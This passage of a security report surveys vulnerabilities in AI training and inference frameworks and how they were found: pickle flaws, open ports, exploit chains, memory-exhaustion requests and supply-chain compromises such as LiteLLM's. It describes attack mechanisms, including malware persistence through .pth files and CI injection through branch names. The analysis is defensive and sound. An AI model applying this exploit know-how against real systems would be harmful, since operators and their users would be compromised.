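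Some of the projects had copied the code. The vulnerable file in SGLang began with "Adapted from vLLM", and Max Server borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. Lumelsky concludes that copying caused the whole chain of flaws, but shows no copied file linking Meta's code to vLLM's or NVIDIA's. The Hacker News (2025) calls the Meta flaw the root cause, but we know only that Oligo found it first. Developers could easily have chosen the same convenient function independently.

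The remedy depends on the cause. If copying is the cause, a project that fixes a flaw should look for copies of its code elsewhere and warn their maintainers. If the cause is a convenient function, each project can ban the function and have an automated check reject any new use of it. Both causes seem to contribute, and the automated check takes much less work than searching for copies.

The projects responded in different ways:

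| Framework | Date of disclosure | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Stack | October 2024 | Replaced pickle with JSON |
| vLLM | May 2025 | Made a newer engine without the flaw the default |
| TensorRT-LLM | May 2025 | Added a keyed check on each message |
| Max Server | June 2025 | Replaced pickle with MessagePack |
| SGLang | November 2025 | Incomplete fixes at that date |
| Sarathi-Serve | November 2025 | No fix at that date |
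| LMDeploy | 2026 | Replaced pickle with JSON |
| LMCache | October 2026 | Removed pickle and listed the permitted types |

NVIDIA's keyed check is an HMAC, a short code that the sender calculates from the message and a secret key. The receiver repeats the calculation before it unpickles anything and drops the message if the codes differ. This blocks attackers who lack the key, but not those who have taken over a machine in the cluster, because that machine has the key and can send malicious pickles that pass the check to all the others. Replacing pickle stops malicious pickles from either source, but without the HMAC, attackers who lack the key could still send ordinary commands, so a channel needs both measures.

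vLLM's change of default protected most users, but only as long as they didn't switch back to the old engine.

When a project repairs one channel at a time, the same weakness can remain in others, as happened with SGLang. In 2026 Orca Security, another security company, reported two more flaws that allowed remote code execution through pickle, one in the part that generates images and other media and the other in disaggregated serving. The maintainers had not responded when Orca published, and no patch was available. CERT/CC, which coordinated the disclosure, later listed version 0.5.10 as the fix and advised maintainers to avoid pickle functions altogether. In July, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, recorded the same weakness in another SGLang channel in *CVE-2026-14890* (2026). This channel backs up parts of a model spread over several GPUs. INCIBE gave the flaw a score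 of 9.1, which applies only when an operator has turned the feature on and others can reach it over the network.

Smaller frameworks have had the problem too. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-26210* describes it in KTransformers, where a scheduler listened on every network interface. LightLLM refused to listen on localhost, according to *CVE-2026-26220* (CVE Reports, 2026), so operators could not choose the safer setting. If that is right, it is hard to blame them for exposing the port.

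Removing pickle also doesn't prevent ordinary memory errors, such as the llama.cpp flaw of November 2026. Messages in that channel refer directly to locations in the server's memory, and ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) explains that the server gave any client the starting addresses of its memory blocks. Sharing addresses lets two trusted programs work together quickly, but it gives a hostile client much of what it needs for an attack.

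### Management interfaces open by default

TorchServe was an inference server that Meta and Amazon developed for PyTorch models. It had a separate management interface that let an administrator add a model by giving its web address. In October 2023, Oligo published a set of flaws called ShellTorch. In TorchServe's default configuration, the management interface listened on every network interface and required no login, and the server would fetch a model from any web address. An attacker who could reach the server over the network could therefore make it download and load a malicious model, which ran the attacker's code.

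Together, these choices let anyone on the network install a program. Each would have been less serious alone, since an administrator needs to add models, models can contain code, and a login matters less if only the local machine can connect. In version 0.8.2, TorchServe's developers added a warning for operators who kept the default list of permitted addresses, but the default still allowed any address. The project has since ended, so ShellTorch is mainly of historical interest.

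The same mistake appeared in LMCache three years later. A GitHub user reported several more flaws the day before JFrog's disclosure. The Hacker News treated the reports cautiously because they came from one account and the maintainers had not confirmed them, but vuln.today's *Lmcache* lists CVE entries for the flaws from the following day. The flaws are in management services that accept commands without a login and, in at least two cases, listen on every network interface by default. Depending on the service, an attacker could read stored credentials, delete cached data or run code. The developers changed one of these services to listen only on localhost by default in test releases of 0.5.6.

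An open management port is easier to exploit than a pickle flaw because the attacker can send the same command an administrator would, without crafting a special message. Developers can also prevent this attack more easily, by having the server listen only on localhost unless the operator has set a password.

### Attacks through the public port

An operator can hide internal and management ports behind a firewall, but a public service has to leave the port for users' requests open. In 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found a way to take over Triton Inference Server through that port. The attack, described in *Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, uses a chain of flaws that starts with a small information leak.

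Triton runs Python models in a separate process and exchanges data with it through shared memory, which both processes can read and write. This memory area has a random name that outsiders should not know. According to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Triton Vulnerabilities Could Let Attackers Hijack AI Inference Servers*, an attacker could cause an error by sending a very large request, and the error message contained the full name. Triton also lets users' programs register their own shared memory to avoid copying large inputs, but it did not check whether a registered name belonged to a user or to Triton itself. With the leaked name, an attacker could register the internal area, alter its data, and from there get the server to run code.

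According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerabilities Found in NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server*, Wiz reported the vulnerability chain on 15 May 2025 and NVIDIA acknowledged it the next day. NVIDIA released the patch, version 25.07, on 4 August. The same update fixed 14 other vulnerabilities.

A developer who saw only the error message might have considered it a minor bug, and one who saw only the missing check might have assumed the random name would keep attackers out. Fixing either flaw would have stopped the attack, so even a seemingly minor requirement that error messages contain no internal details would have prevented a takeover.

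vLLM had a comparable chain, which Mondoo's *A chain of vulnerabilities in vLLM allow Remote Code Execution (RCE)* describes. Models that accept video can take a web address in a request, and vLLM then downloads the video and decodes it. A flaw in the decoder of OpenCV, an image library that vLLM depends on, let a crafted video write outside its memory. Operating systems place a program's memory at unpredictable addresses to make such errors hard to exploit, but vLLM also leaked an address. Together, the two flaws gave remote code execution.

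A default vLLM installation had no authentication, so any caller could attempt the attack. Setting an API key did not prevent it, because one route processed the request before checking the key. Only servers with a video model were affected, and version 0.14.1 fixed the vulnerability chain. Of these flaws, only the missing authentication relates to the assumption of a private network. Users are supposed to send videos, so the framework has to handle bad ones safely.

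#### Running the server out of memory

Many attacks on the public port only crash the server. They usually send a small file that becomes enormous when the server unpacks it. vLLM rejected audio files larger than 25 megabytes, but it checked their compressed size. Corgea's *vLLM* reports that a 25-megabyte file grew to about 14.9 gigabytes when decoded, so ten such requests at once would need 149 gigabytes. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-5497* describes the same effect from a single request with too many video frames.

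CVE-2026-116177 involves images. Pillow, the usual Python library for reading images, has a process-wide limit on how many pixels it will accept, to stop such attacks. Ferris (2026), in *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0*, explains that vLLM's code for the Nemotron-VL family of models changed this limit when it started, leaving requests through that code without an effective limit. An image of 50,000 by 50,000 pixels needs 7.5 gigabytes of memory at three bytes per pixel, but if it is all one colour, the compressed file can be smaller than ten megabytes.

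The flaw affected versions 0.10.2 to 0.24 and has a score of 7.5. Ferris wrote on 26 October that vLLM had patched it that week, but the fix is in version 0.25.0, and vLLM had already released version 0.30.0 by 22 September. At one release every two weeks, version 0.25.0 probably dates from July. Operators who kept up with releases would have been protected from the flaw months before the news, unlike those who waited for a security warning.

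Ferris argues that a score of 7.5 understates the harm, because GPU servers are expensive and slow to restart. The argument has some merit. A server that reads weights from storage at 2 gigabytes a second needs 70 seconds to reload a 140-gigabyte model, and the attacker can repeat the request as soon as the server is back. A few requests an hour could make the service useless. But the attacker gains no data or control, and scoring this like remote code execution would make the score less useful for deciding what to fix first.

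Ferris also recommends authentication in front of the server. This helps a company whose only users are its staff. A public service has to give accounts to strangers, and any of them can send the oversized image, although the operator will know which account to block. A better fix is for the framework to check an image's dimensions before decoding it and to stop decoding audio once it passes a set size.

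Attackers can also crash a server or use up its memory without a compressed file. Before version 0.30.0, one malformed value in a request could crash a vLLM engine connected to LMCache, a flaw with a score of 6.5. In late November, OffSeq recorded a flaw in LMDeploy's disaggregated serving that lets a caller use up the server's memory without logging in.

### Ray and the dispute over unsafe defaults

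Ray lets users submit any program as a job and runs it across a cluster. In 2023, the security company Bishop Fox reported that anyone who could reach the job submission interface could use it, because Ray had no authentication. The CVE catalogue lists this as CVE-2023-48022, with a severity score of 9.8.

Anyscale, the company behind Ray, fixed several other flaws that researchers reported at the time but disputed this one. It argued that Ray was working as designed and that operators who put it on the internet had made a mistake, because the documentation told them to run Ray only on a controlled network and to let only trusted people submit code. Anyscale added that organisations should not rely on authentication inside Ray to isolate users from each other, since a firewall and separate clusters do this better. It still agreed to add authentication later as an extra layer.

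This argument is partly sound. Checking the content of jobs could not make Ray safe, because a scheduler cannot distinguish a malicious program from a useful one. PyTorch's maintainers take the same view of their distributed features. Requiring a login also would not stop a legitimate user with bad intentions.

Critics replied that an unsafe default is itself a flaw. Cloud networks are complicated, people open ports by accident, and a warning in the documentation doesn't stop them. Redis had already faced this problem. After attackers broke into many open Redis databases, its developers changed the program in 2016 to reject connections from other machines by default if the operator has set no password. This protects careless operators and adds only a minute of setup for careful ones.

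The attacks that followed support the critics. In March 2024, Oligo described a campaign it called ShadowRay, in which attackers had been using open Ray clusters since September 2023 to mine cryptocurrency on the GPUs and collect passwords and cloud keys. In November 2025, Oligo reported a second campaign through the same interface. The attackers used Ray's scheduling to spread their mining software across each cluster, then used the captured clusters to find and attack others. The operators had indeed ignored the documentation, but they were still ignoring it after two years of warnings.

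A newer flaw, CVE-2025-62593, also affected people who had followed the advice. According to SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026), it let a malicious web page or advertisement reach a copy of Ray running on a developer's own computer. A browser normally lets a page exchange data freely only with the site it came from. In a DNS rebinding attack, the attacker serves the page and then changes the site's address to that of the victim's machine. The browser still treats both addresses as the same site, so the page can submit a job to the local copy of Ray.

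Ray's developers had tried to block requests from browsers by rejecting any with identifying text that began with "Mozilla", as it normally does for browsers, but a page in Firefox or Safari can change that text. The flaw has a CVSS 4 score of 9.4 and is fixed in Ray 2.52.0. In August 2026, nine months after disclosure, the American cybersecurity agency CISA said attackers were exploiting the flaw and gave federal agencies three days to fix it.

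This case weakens Anyscale's position more than the two campaigns do. A developer who ran Ray on a laptop and opened no ports had kept it off untrusted networks in the ordinary sense, but a website the developer visited could still attack it. If Ray had required a secret token with each job, the website would not have had one to send. Version 2.52.0 also introduced token authentication, but left it off by default.

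The dispute also affects operators, because some scanning tools leave out entries that the catalogue marks as disputed, such as CVE-2023-48022. CVE-2024-48063, which concerns code execution through PyTorch's distributed features, is also marked as disputed because PyTorch's developers intend the features to work that way. LMCache's open port, by contrast, received a severity score of 9.8. An operator who relies on such a scanner could get an urgent warning about LMCache but none about an open Ray cluster.

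## How do attackers tamper with a framework's releases?

An operator who installs a tampered framework update can end up running an attacker's code, even after refusing every pickled checkpoint and closing every internal port.

An open-source framework usually reaches its users in four steps:

1. Maintainers approve changes to the source code in a repository, usually on GitHub, from their personal accounts.
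2. Build machines fetch the source and turn it into installable files. The same machines often test changes that outsiders propose.
3. The release pipeline uploads the files to a package index such as PyPI. It proves its identity with a token, which is a long password for programs, or in some similar way.
4. The user's installer looks up the framework by name, downloads it, and then looks up the names of its dependencies.

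An attacker who controls any of these steps can put code on users' machines, because the later steps pass it on like any other code.

### torchtriton and dependency confusion

PyTorch publishes an experimental "nightly" build for people who want the newest features. In December 2022, this build depended on a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch's developers hosted on their own index. They had not registered the name on PyPI, and on 25 December a stranger registered it and uploaded a malicious package under it.

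People installing the nightly build told pip, Python's standard installer, to search PyTorch's index as well as PyPI. pip gives neither index priority and normally installs the highest version number it finds. If PyTorch's index offers version 2.0 of a package and PyPI offers 3.0, pip installs the one from PyPI. Anyone who installed the Linux nightly build with pip between 25 and 30 December could therefore have received the stranger's package. Security engineers call this kind of attack dependency confusion. The researcher Alex Birsan made it famous in 2021 by using it to run code inside Apple, Microsoft and dozens of other companies.

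The package contained a program that read the machine's environment variables, the user's SSH keys (which give access to other machines) and up to a thousand files from the home directory. It sent this data out disguised as DNS queries, which computers use to look up a website's address and firewalls rarely block. The program ran only when other code imported the triton package, which PyTorch did not do by default, so some people who installed it probably had no data stolen.

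The attacker needed no access to PyTorch's accounts, source code or machines. PyTorch's developers renamed the dependency and registered the new name on PyPI themselves. This protects only that name, so other projects with private packages have to take the same precaution themselves. uv, a newer installer, addresses the cause by stopping at the first index that has the package by default.

### PyTorch's build machines

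PyTorch's developers test proposed changes on machines that the project runs itself. Under GitHub's default rule, a maintainer had to approve the tests for a stranger's first contribution, but not for later ones. In 2023, security researchers Adnan Khan and John Stawinski corrected a typo in a documentation file. Once a maintainer accepted the correction, the researchers counted as contributors, and their next proposal ran their own code on a PyTorch build machine without anyone's approval.

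The machine did not reset itself between jobs, so Khan and Stawinski left a program running on it and waited for jobs with more privileges. They collected tokens from those jobs with access to more than 90 of the PyTorch organisation's repositories, and keys to the cloud storage that PyTorch used to distribute releases. They could have used these to replace a PyTorch release. They reported the problem to Meta in August 2023 and published the details in January 2024.

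No user received a tampered PyTorch from this, so it is evidence that such an attack was possible, not that attackers were carrying it out. But an attacker needed only one corrected typo to get in. PyTorch now requires approval for outsiders' code, which closes this route if the person approving reads the code. Wiping the machine after every job would probably have prevented the theft even after a careless approval.

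### The Ultralytics compromise

In December 2024, attackers got into the build process of Ultralytics, a PyTorch-based library for training and running image-recognition models. When an outsider proposed a change, one of the project's automated jobs inserted the name of the outsider's branch, or working copy, into a command. The attackers put commands in their branch names, and the build machine ran them.

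That job did not have permission to publish releases, but it could write to a cache of files that the publishing job later reused. The publishing job combined clean source code with the altered cache and produced version 8.3.41, which mined cryptocurrency on users' machines. Reviewing the source code on GitHub would not have revealed the tampering.

The release stayed on PyPI for about half a day. The maintainers then published version 8.3.42, meant as a clean replacement, through the same pipeline, and it contained the miner too. Two days later, versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 appeared, also with a miner. PyPI found that the attacker had uploaded these directly with an old PyPI token. Ultralytics had already switched to trusted publishing, in which PyPI accepts files from a named pipeline that holds no permanent token, but nobody had revoked the old token.

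Mining software is easy to notice because it keeps the processors busy. An attacker with the same access could have delivered something much quieter.

### Why a gateway's compromise matters to frameworks

The two compromises of LiteLLM in 2026 are unusually well documented, because its maintainers published a detailed account of the October attack. LiteLLM is a gateway to models rather than a training or inference framework, but neither attack relied on anything specific to gateways. Like PyTorch and vLLM, LiteLLM keeps its source code on GitHub and publishes its releases on PyPI and in Docker registries. The October malware also ran in any Python program that shared an installation with LiteLLM, which could include a framework.

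The LiteLLM attack is a poorer guide to how often frameworks will be attacked this way. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* that a gateway such as LiteLLM holds the most valuable keys in an organisation's AI software, because it needs an account with every model provider. Those keys may attract thieves who would not bother with a training library. PyTorch, however, has far more build machines to protect.

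### March 2026: a token stolen through a security scanner

The March attack began with Trivy, the security scanner. According to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026), a group called TeamPCP published a malicious version of Trivy on 19 March. The group also changed 75 of the 76 version labels on the ready-made component that runs Trivy in build jobs. A project that requested an older version by its label could therefore also receive the malicious code.

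The attackers got LiteLLM's publishing token through Trivy, which LiteLLM's pipeline ran. On 24 March at 10:39 UTC they uploaded version 1.82.7, and 1.82.8 soon afterwards. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), they bypassed the official pipeline and uploaded the files directly to PyPI, which quarantined them after about 40 minutes. The official Docker image was unaffected because its developers had fixed the exact version of every dependency.

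*litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how FutureSearch, a company outside the project, reported the attack to PyPI. Hundreds of bots then flooded the public discussion on GitHub, and the project owner's account closed the discussion as "not planned". FutureSearch concluded that the attackers had very likely taken over that account too.

The March attack did a lot of damage in forty minutes. *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the security company Hudson Rock later analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of data from the attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of AWS, Samsung and Cisco. Not all of these companies were necessarily victims. A company's domain could appear because one of its own machines installed the package, or perhaps only because someone else's machine held a login for its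 service.

### What LiteLLM changed after March

LiteLLM replaced its maintainers' credentials and brought in Mandiant, Google's incident-response company. By 30 March it had a new release pipeline with isolated environments and stricter checks, and it began signing its Docker images. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* notes that it also moved releases into a separate repository. It appears to have adopted trusted publishing, since its staff responded to the October attack by removing the links through which public registries trusted its GitHub organisation.

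According to LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* (2026), the security company Veria Labs independently checked LiteLLM's finding that the 20 versions before the attack were clean, then audited the gateway's code. On 8 September, LiteLLM announced an updated SOC 2 Type 2 report, in which an outside auditor assesses how a company's security controls worked over a period of months. By then, the leaked key that led to the October attack had been public for more than three months.

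LiteLLM did avoid one attack in this period. In May, attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python packages, one of them Mistral's library for calling its models. LiteLLM explained that its code called Mistral's service directly and never installed the library, which was enough to protect it from this attack.

### October 2026: from a leaked key to a signed release

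Jensen, LiteLLM's director of security, and Wang, one of its engineers, trace the October attack back to 27 May in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (2026). That day, someone at LiteLLM put into a public repository a configuration file containing the master key to the LiteLLM Agent Platform. Colleagues quickly noticed, overwrote the file and listed the keys that needed revoking, but nobody revoked the master key.

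A key published on GitHub remains a risk until it stops working, because overwriting the file does not reliably remove the old version. Jensen and Wang link to the old version in their write-up.

The Agent Platform was an experimental tool that let AI agents propose changes to LiteLLM's code. It needed a GitHub token to do this, and it had an unrestricted one from the account of the person who owned LiteLLM's whole GitHub organisation. GitHub normally asks owners to confirm their identity again before sensitive actions, but not when the action uses this type of token. The tool's developers could have given it a separate account with limited rights instead.

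The attackers used the master key on 10 October, 136 days after the leak, and took the owner's token. That evening they created temporary branches in two repositories and ran jobs there that sent the build system's secrets to an outside address. The Hacker News reports that the jobs ran between 22:11 and 22:12 UTC and that the attackers deleted the records minutes later. The stolen secrets included tokens from two engineers with maintainer rights. *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain* (Zanki, 2026) reports that the security company Socket independently found traces of the jobs.

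The attackers also got into several other internal systems, where they mainly looked for keys to AI providers' models. On 21 October, they turned to the release pipeline. The times below are in UTC.

| Time on 21 October | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 10:08 to 11:08 | The attackers override the release repository's protections and change where the pipeline gets its source code |
| 11:39 | Version 1.107.0 appears on PyPI |
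| 11:46 | The malicious Docker images appear |
| 11:53 | The attackers start deleting the pipeline's records |
| 12:06 | Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reports the attack |
| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM's staff become aware of it |
| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines the package |
| 14:20 | LiteLLM finishes removing or replacing the Docker images |

The attackers first proposed a normal-looking change to the release repository but could not get the required approval. They then used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions and make the change. After that, the pipeline took its source from a repository under "Berri-AI" rather than the real organisation, "BerriAI".

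A release normally also needed two people. An authorised engineer started it, and a special account that worked only on one device in LiteLLM's office approved it. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed this rule to speed up releases and bug fixes, so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attackers had tokens from two engineers and used one to start the release and the other to approve it. The official pipeline then built, signed and published their code.

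The malicious version was on PyPI for 104 minutes, and the Docker images stayed up for 154. LiteLLM took longer to remove the Docker images because it was early morning in California and someone had to wake the people with access to the registry. Part of the delay came from the staff learning of the attack almost an hour after Machluf reported it.

### How version 1.107.0 ran without anyone importing it

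When Python starts, it reads every file ending in ".pth" in the folder that holds installed packages. These files normally list extra folders to search, but Python also executes any line in them that begins with "import". Version 1.107.0 included a file called cook.pth with the single line "import cook", and the module named cook started the malware. (PyTorch checkpoints often have the same ending, but Python does not treat them this way unless one is in that folder.)

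The malware therefore ran whenever any Python program started from that installation, whether or not the program used LiteLLM. If an operator had put LiteLLM in the same installation as vLLM or PyTorch, starting the inference server or a training job also started the malware. The March attackers had used the same method in version 1.82.8. In version 1.82.7, their malware ran only when a program imported LiteLLM's gateway module, according to HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026).

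The October malware collected SSH keys, credentials for Kubernetes, Docker and the big cloud services, build-system secrets, tokens for AI coding tools, environment variables, and passwords saved in browsers. It took the model providers' keys from the gateway's database. Cornelißen adds that on a rented cloud machine, the malware requested the machine's own credentials from the cloud provider's internal service. It encrypted all this data and sent it to a domain that looked like one of LiteLLM's.

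In *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, Singh (2026) found a second component, a backdoor in sitecustomize.py, which Python also loads at start-up. The backdoor started a background process that checked a GitHub repository every hour for a server's address and ran whatever Python code that server sent. On the day of the attack, The Hacker News' *LiteLLM Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Delivering Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (2026) reported that the repository had already disappeared.

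Besides installing a clean version, victims had to replace every credential the machine could reach, because the attackers might already have copies. According to the Korean write-up, they also had to delete the malicious files before reinstalling LiteLLM. One reason for this order is that pip is a Python program, so running it in the infected installation would start the malware again.

### Why the new protections failed

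The March attack and the October attack entered the path at different points, and LiteLLM had mainly defended the point of the March attack.

| Protection in place by October | Effect on a repeat of March | What happened in October |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted publishing (apparently) | No permanent PyPI token to steal | The attackers published through the trusted pipeline |
| Separate, restricted release repository | A stolen token from the scanning job should not reach it | It stopped the first attempt, but the owner's token overrode it |
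| Approval from an account tied to one device | No effect, since the attackers uploaded directly | LiteLLM had relaxed the rule that week |
| Signed Docker images | Users could reject images built elsewhere | The official pipeline signed the malicious images |

A fuller account two days after the attack shows that the restrictions on LiteLLM's release repository and the approval rule were settings in the same GitHub organisation, whose owner could change all of them. The controls were therefore not independent, although LiteLLM had written on the day of the attack that the attacker had to defeat "multiple independent security controls".

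If three controls each fail 1% of the time and the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a million. But if a single token can switch off all three, they fail together whenever an attacker gets that token, and adding a fourth control that the same token can switch off hardly helps.

Jensen and Wang acknowledge that the attackers could have relaxed the approval rule themselves, and write that they probably used the engineers' tokens to leave fewer suspicious entries in the logs. LiteLLM's decision to relax the rule therefore probably made the attack harder to notice rather than making it possible. The unrevoked master key and the unrestricted owner's token were more important. If the Agent Platform's token had only allowed it to propose changes, the attackers would still have needed a maintainer to accept them.

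The signature was genuine in that LiteLLM's pipeline had made it. A signature can prove which pipeline produced a file, but not that the pipeline started from untampered source code. On 15 November LiteLLM stopped signing with a stored key, so attackers can no longer steal one, though the October attackers had not needed to.

Comparing the published package with the official source code might have exposed both attacks. LiteLLM found no malicious code in its main repository in March, and in October the code came from a lookalike repository, so in each case the package should have contained files that the official source did not. LiteLLM compared releases 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 this way after the March attack, but the comparison protects users only if someone makes it before a release goes out. It would also have worked against the first Ultralytics releases, but not against torchtriton, where the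 official package was clean and pip fetched a different one.

### What is still unknown

Nobody has published a count of the October victims, and Neely (2026), in *The plumbing is now the target (LiteLLM)*, noted ten days later that the number of systems that had installed the bad version was still unknown. The package was available on PyPI more than twice as long as in March, and this time the official Docker images were also malicious, which suggests there were more victims. But people who had learned from March to specify an exact version would have been safe, and customers who used LiteLLM's private enterprise registry were safe too.

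The attackers' identity is also unknown. They used the same start-up trick as TeamPCP, but after March anyone could have copied it. They may have collected the master key in May and waited to use it, or come across it in October.

LiteLLM's first explanation was wrong or incomplete. On 22 October, Markovic reported that the company believed the attackers had taken the tokens from the logs of an internal LiteLLM server, which they had probably entered through a recently patched vulnerability. A day later, the company replaced that explanation with the one about the leaked key. The newer explanation is based on a completed investigation and is much more specific, but it comes from the company that was attacked, and the attackers deleted some of the records that would help others check it.

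## How common are these flaws, and how are they found?

Nobody knows how many exploitable flaws training and inference frameworks contain. Researchers have counted ordinary bugs, published vulnerabilities, outdated dependencies and servers left open to the internet. These counts show that bugs are common and that many people don't install the fixes. They are much weaker evidence about which framework is safest, or whether frameworks are getting safer.

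### Ordinary bugs and exploitable flaws

Liu and colleagues studied inference engines using public bug reports from llama.cpp, vLLM, DeepSpeed, TensorRT-LLM and a smaller engine called MLC-LLM. By 1 December 2024, the five projects had closed 2,488 issues labelled as bugs. The researchers took a random sample from each project and removed reports that did not describe a bug in the engine, leaving 929. They worked out what had gone wrong in each and why.

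About 65% of the bugs made the engine crash. Most of the others produced wrong output, broke a feature or slowed the engine down. The researchers sorted the causes into 28 kinds, in five groups:

| Group | Share of causes | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Functionality | 41% | vLLM calculated the positions of words wrongly and produced the wrong text |
| Environment | 29% | llama.cpp crashed when it used Apple's graphics software |
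| Configuration | 23% | DeepSpeed failed to split a model across GPUs under some settings |
| Input and output | 4% | A malformed setting in a request made llama.cpp hang |
| Resources | 4% | TensorRT-LLM could release the same resource twice |

Many of these bugs are useless to an attacker. A bug is an exploitable flaw only if someone can trigger it on another person's machine and gain something, such as data, control or the power to shut down a service. When llama.cpp failed to compile because an Apple file was missing, the failure affected only the person compiling it. But vLLM had a bug that crashed the server when a request asked for output in a particular format, so anyone who could send requests could stop the service.

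Liu and colleagues did not sort the bugs this way, so their sample can't show what share is exploitable. The sample probably also misses many of the worst flaws, because projects usually ask people to report security problems privately.

*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) covers 295 security advisories on GitHub for software related to language models, a category that includes more than frameworks. Code injection was the most common weakness, with 24 cases, followed by command injection and unsafe deserialization, with 22 each. None of the 99 kinds of weakness found was specific to language models. The attacks described so far fit this pattern, since unsafe pickles, missing passwords and unchecked sizes were all familiar problems long before vLLM existed.

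### Why frameworks are hard to test

A test needs an input that triggers the bug and a way to tell that the result is wrong. Both are difficult with frameworks.

Numerical code often has no single correct answer to test against. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of operations matters. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 from left to right, because rounding loses the 1. If the computer does the subtraction first, the answer is 1. An inference server groups requests differently over time, which can change the order of its additions and slightly alter its answers. Testers therefore have to accept small differences, and can miss bugs whose effects are just as small.

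Frameworks also mix programming languages. Users mostly write Python, but the heavy arithmetic runs in native extensions, which are written in languages such as C++ or CUDA, NVIDIA's language for its GPUs. In such code a wrong size can corrupt memory, as in the PyTorch checkpoint flaw of January 2026. *Rise From The Ashes* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from EmbeddingBag, a PyTorch component that accepts only certain combinations of array shapes. The Python interface defined this rule, but the C++ code did not enforce it, so someone who read only one of the two parts could easily miss the problem. Some bugs appear only on one type of chip, so testers need that chip to trigger them.

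Concurrent requests make flaws harder to find because a flaw may appear in only a few of the orders in which a server can run their steps. A server can interleave two ten-step requests in 184,756 different orders, and three in more than 5 trillion.

### Fuzzing inference servers

Fuzzing runs a program on many automatically altered inputs and watches for failures. A traditional fuzzer changes bytes in a file and waits for a crash. This works well for code that reads model files, but it is unlikely to find a flaw that depends on when several valid requests arrive.

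Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, built a fuzzer for this second kind of flaw, called GRIEF, and tried it on vLLM and SGLang. Each input is a timetable that sets when requests arrive, how long they are and whether the user cancels them. GRIEF works as follows:

1. It runs a timetable on a live server and records delays, errors and memory use.
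2. It keeps the timetables that strain the server or cause odd behaviour, and alters them by moving, adding, deleting or combining events.
3. When a result looks suspicious, it replays the timetable under controlled conditions, with the model's usual randomness switched off.
4. If the answer changes, it checks the first token that differs. If the old and new tokens were almost equally likely, rounding could explain the change, so GRIEF drops the case.

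The researchers ran GRIEF for eight hours at a time with a very small model. They reported 15 potential vulnerabilities, although their breakdown by type adds up to 13. The frameworks' developers confirmed 10. Two had CVE numbers when the paper came out, and requests for more were pending.

The most serious type let one user's request corrupt another user's answer. With certain timing, a request could pick up another user's stale results from the server's cache. In tests on school mathematics problems, the victim received a fluent answer with a wrong number in it, and the server reported no error. The victim's wrong answer was identical across three unrelated attacking prompts, so an attacker could corrupt answers this way but not choose their content.

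In another test, eight clients used a vLLM server normally, with a median wait of 12 milliseconds for the first token. An attacker then repeatedly sent a permitted kind of request, one at a time. Over the next 47 minutes, only 16 of the other clients' requests received a first token. The server kept running without reporting an error, so a monitor that only checked whether it was up would have missed the attack.

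GRIEF also crashed SGLang after about two minutes with a timed sequence of 53 events. SGLang accepted each request individually, but together they left its scheduler with an incorrect record of which model add-ons were loaded.

These results suggest that few people had tested the frameworks this way before. They don't show how quickly further fuzzing would find flaws, because the easiest ones usually turn up first.

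### Static analysis with a language model

Static analysis examines code without running it, so it needs neither the right chip nor an input that triggers the bug. But it often raises false alarms, because code that looks dangerous may be safe in context.

Yang and colleagues built a static analyser called PHOENIX that uses OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to look for bugs in PyTorch. They gave it 40 past PyTorch fixes and 16 general types of security weakness. For each fix or weakness, the language model summarises the mistake and names a part of PyTorch where it might occur again. PHOENIX retrieves the code for that part, and the model traces how an array's properties, such as its shape and number type, pass between Python, C++ and CUDA. It reports a bug if one part relies on a condition that another part doesn't guarantee.

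PHOENIX raised 36 alarms, of which the researchers judged 31 to be real bugs. PyTorch's maintainers confirmed 26 and accepted 20 of the researchers' fixes. On the same code, Bandit, a conventional analyser for Python, raised 172 alarms, of which one was a real bug. Clang Static Analyzer, a conventional analyser for C++ and CUDA, raised 218, and none were real bugs. The comparison somewhat favours PHOENIX, since neither of the other tools was designed to follow arrays between languages.

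The researchers put PHOENIX's false-alarm rate at 14%. If the five unconfirmed bugs are also false alarms, the rate rises to 28%, still low enough for a maintainer to check every report. When the researchers left out the step that retrieves the actual code, 60% of the alarms were false, partly because the model invented code that did not exist.

One of the bugs was a missing pair of parentheses. PyTorch divides an area of shared memory into channels, which GPU processes use to signal each other. The correct number of channels is

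size in bytes ÷ (4 × number of processes)

Without the parentheses, the code divided by 4 and then multiplied by the number of processes. With 3,200 bytes and eight processes, there was room for 100 channels, but the check would have allowed 6,400. A program that used channel 5,000 could access memory outside the area. Finding this flaw by running the code would have required a particular setup with several GPUs.

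This is a clear case from 2026 of AI finding bugs in a framework. Some of the bugs could affect security, while others only made the code slow or its error messages misleading. The researchers reported them as bugs and did not present working attacks. The channel bug, for example, would help an attacker only if they could influence the channel number. But attackers can use the same method, and they need only one exploitable bug.

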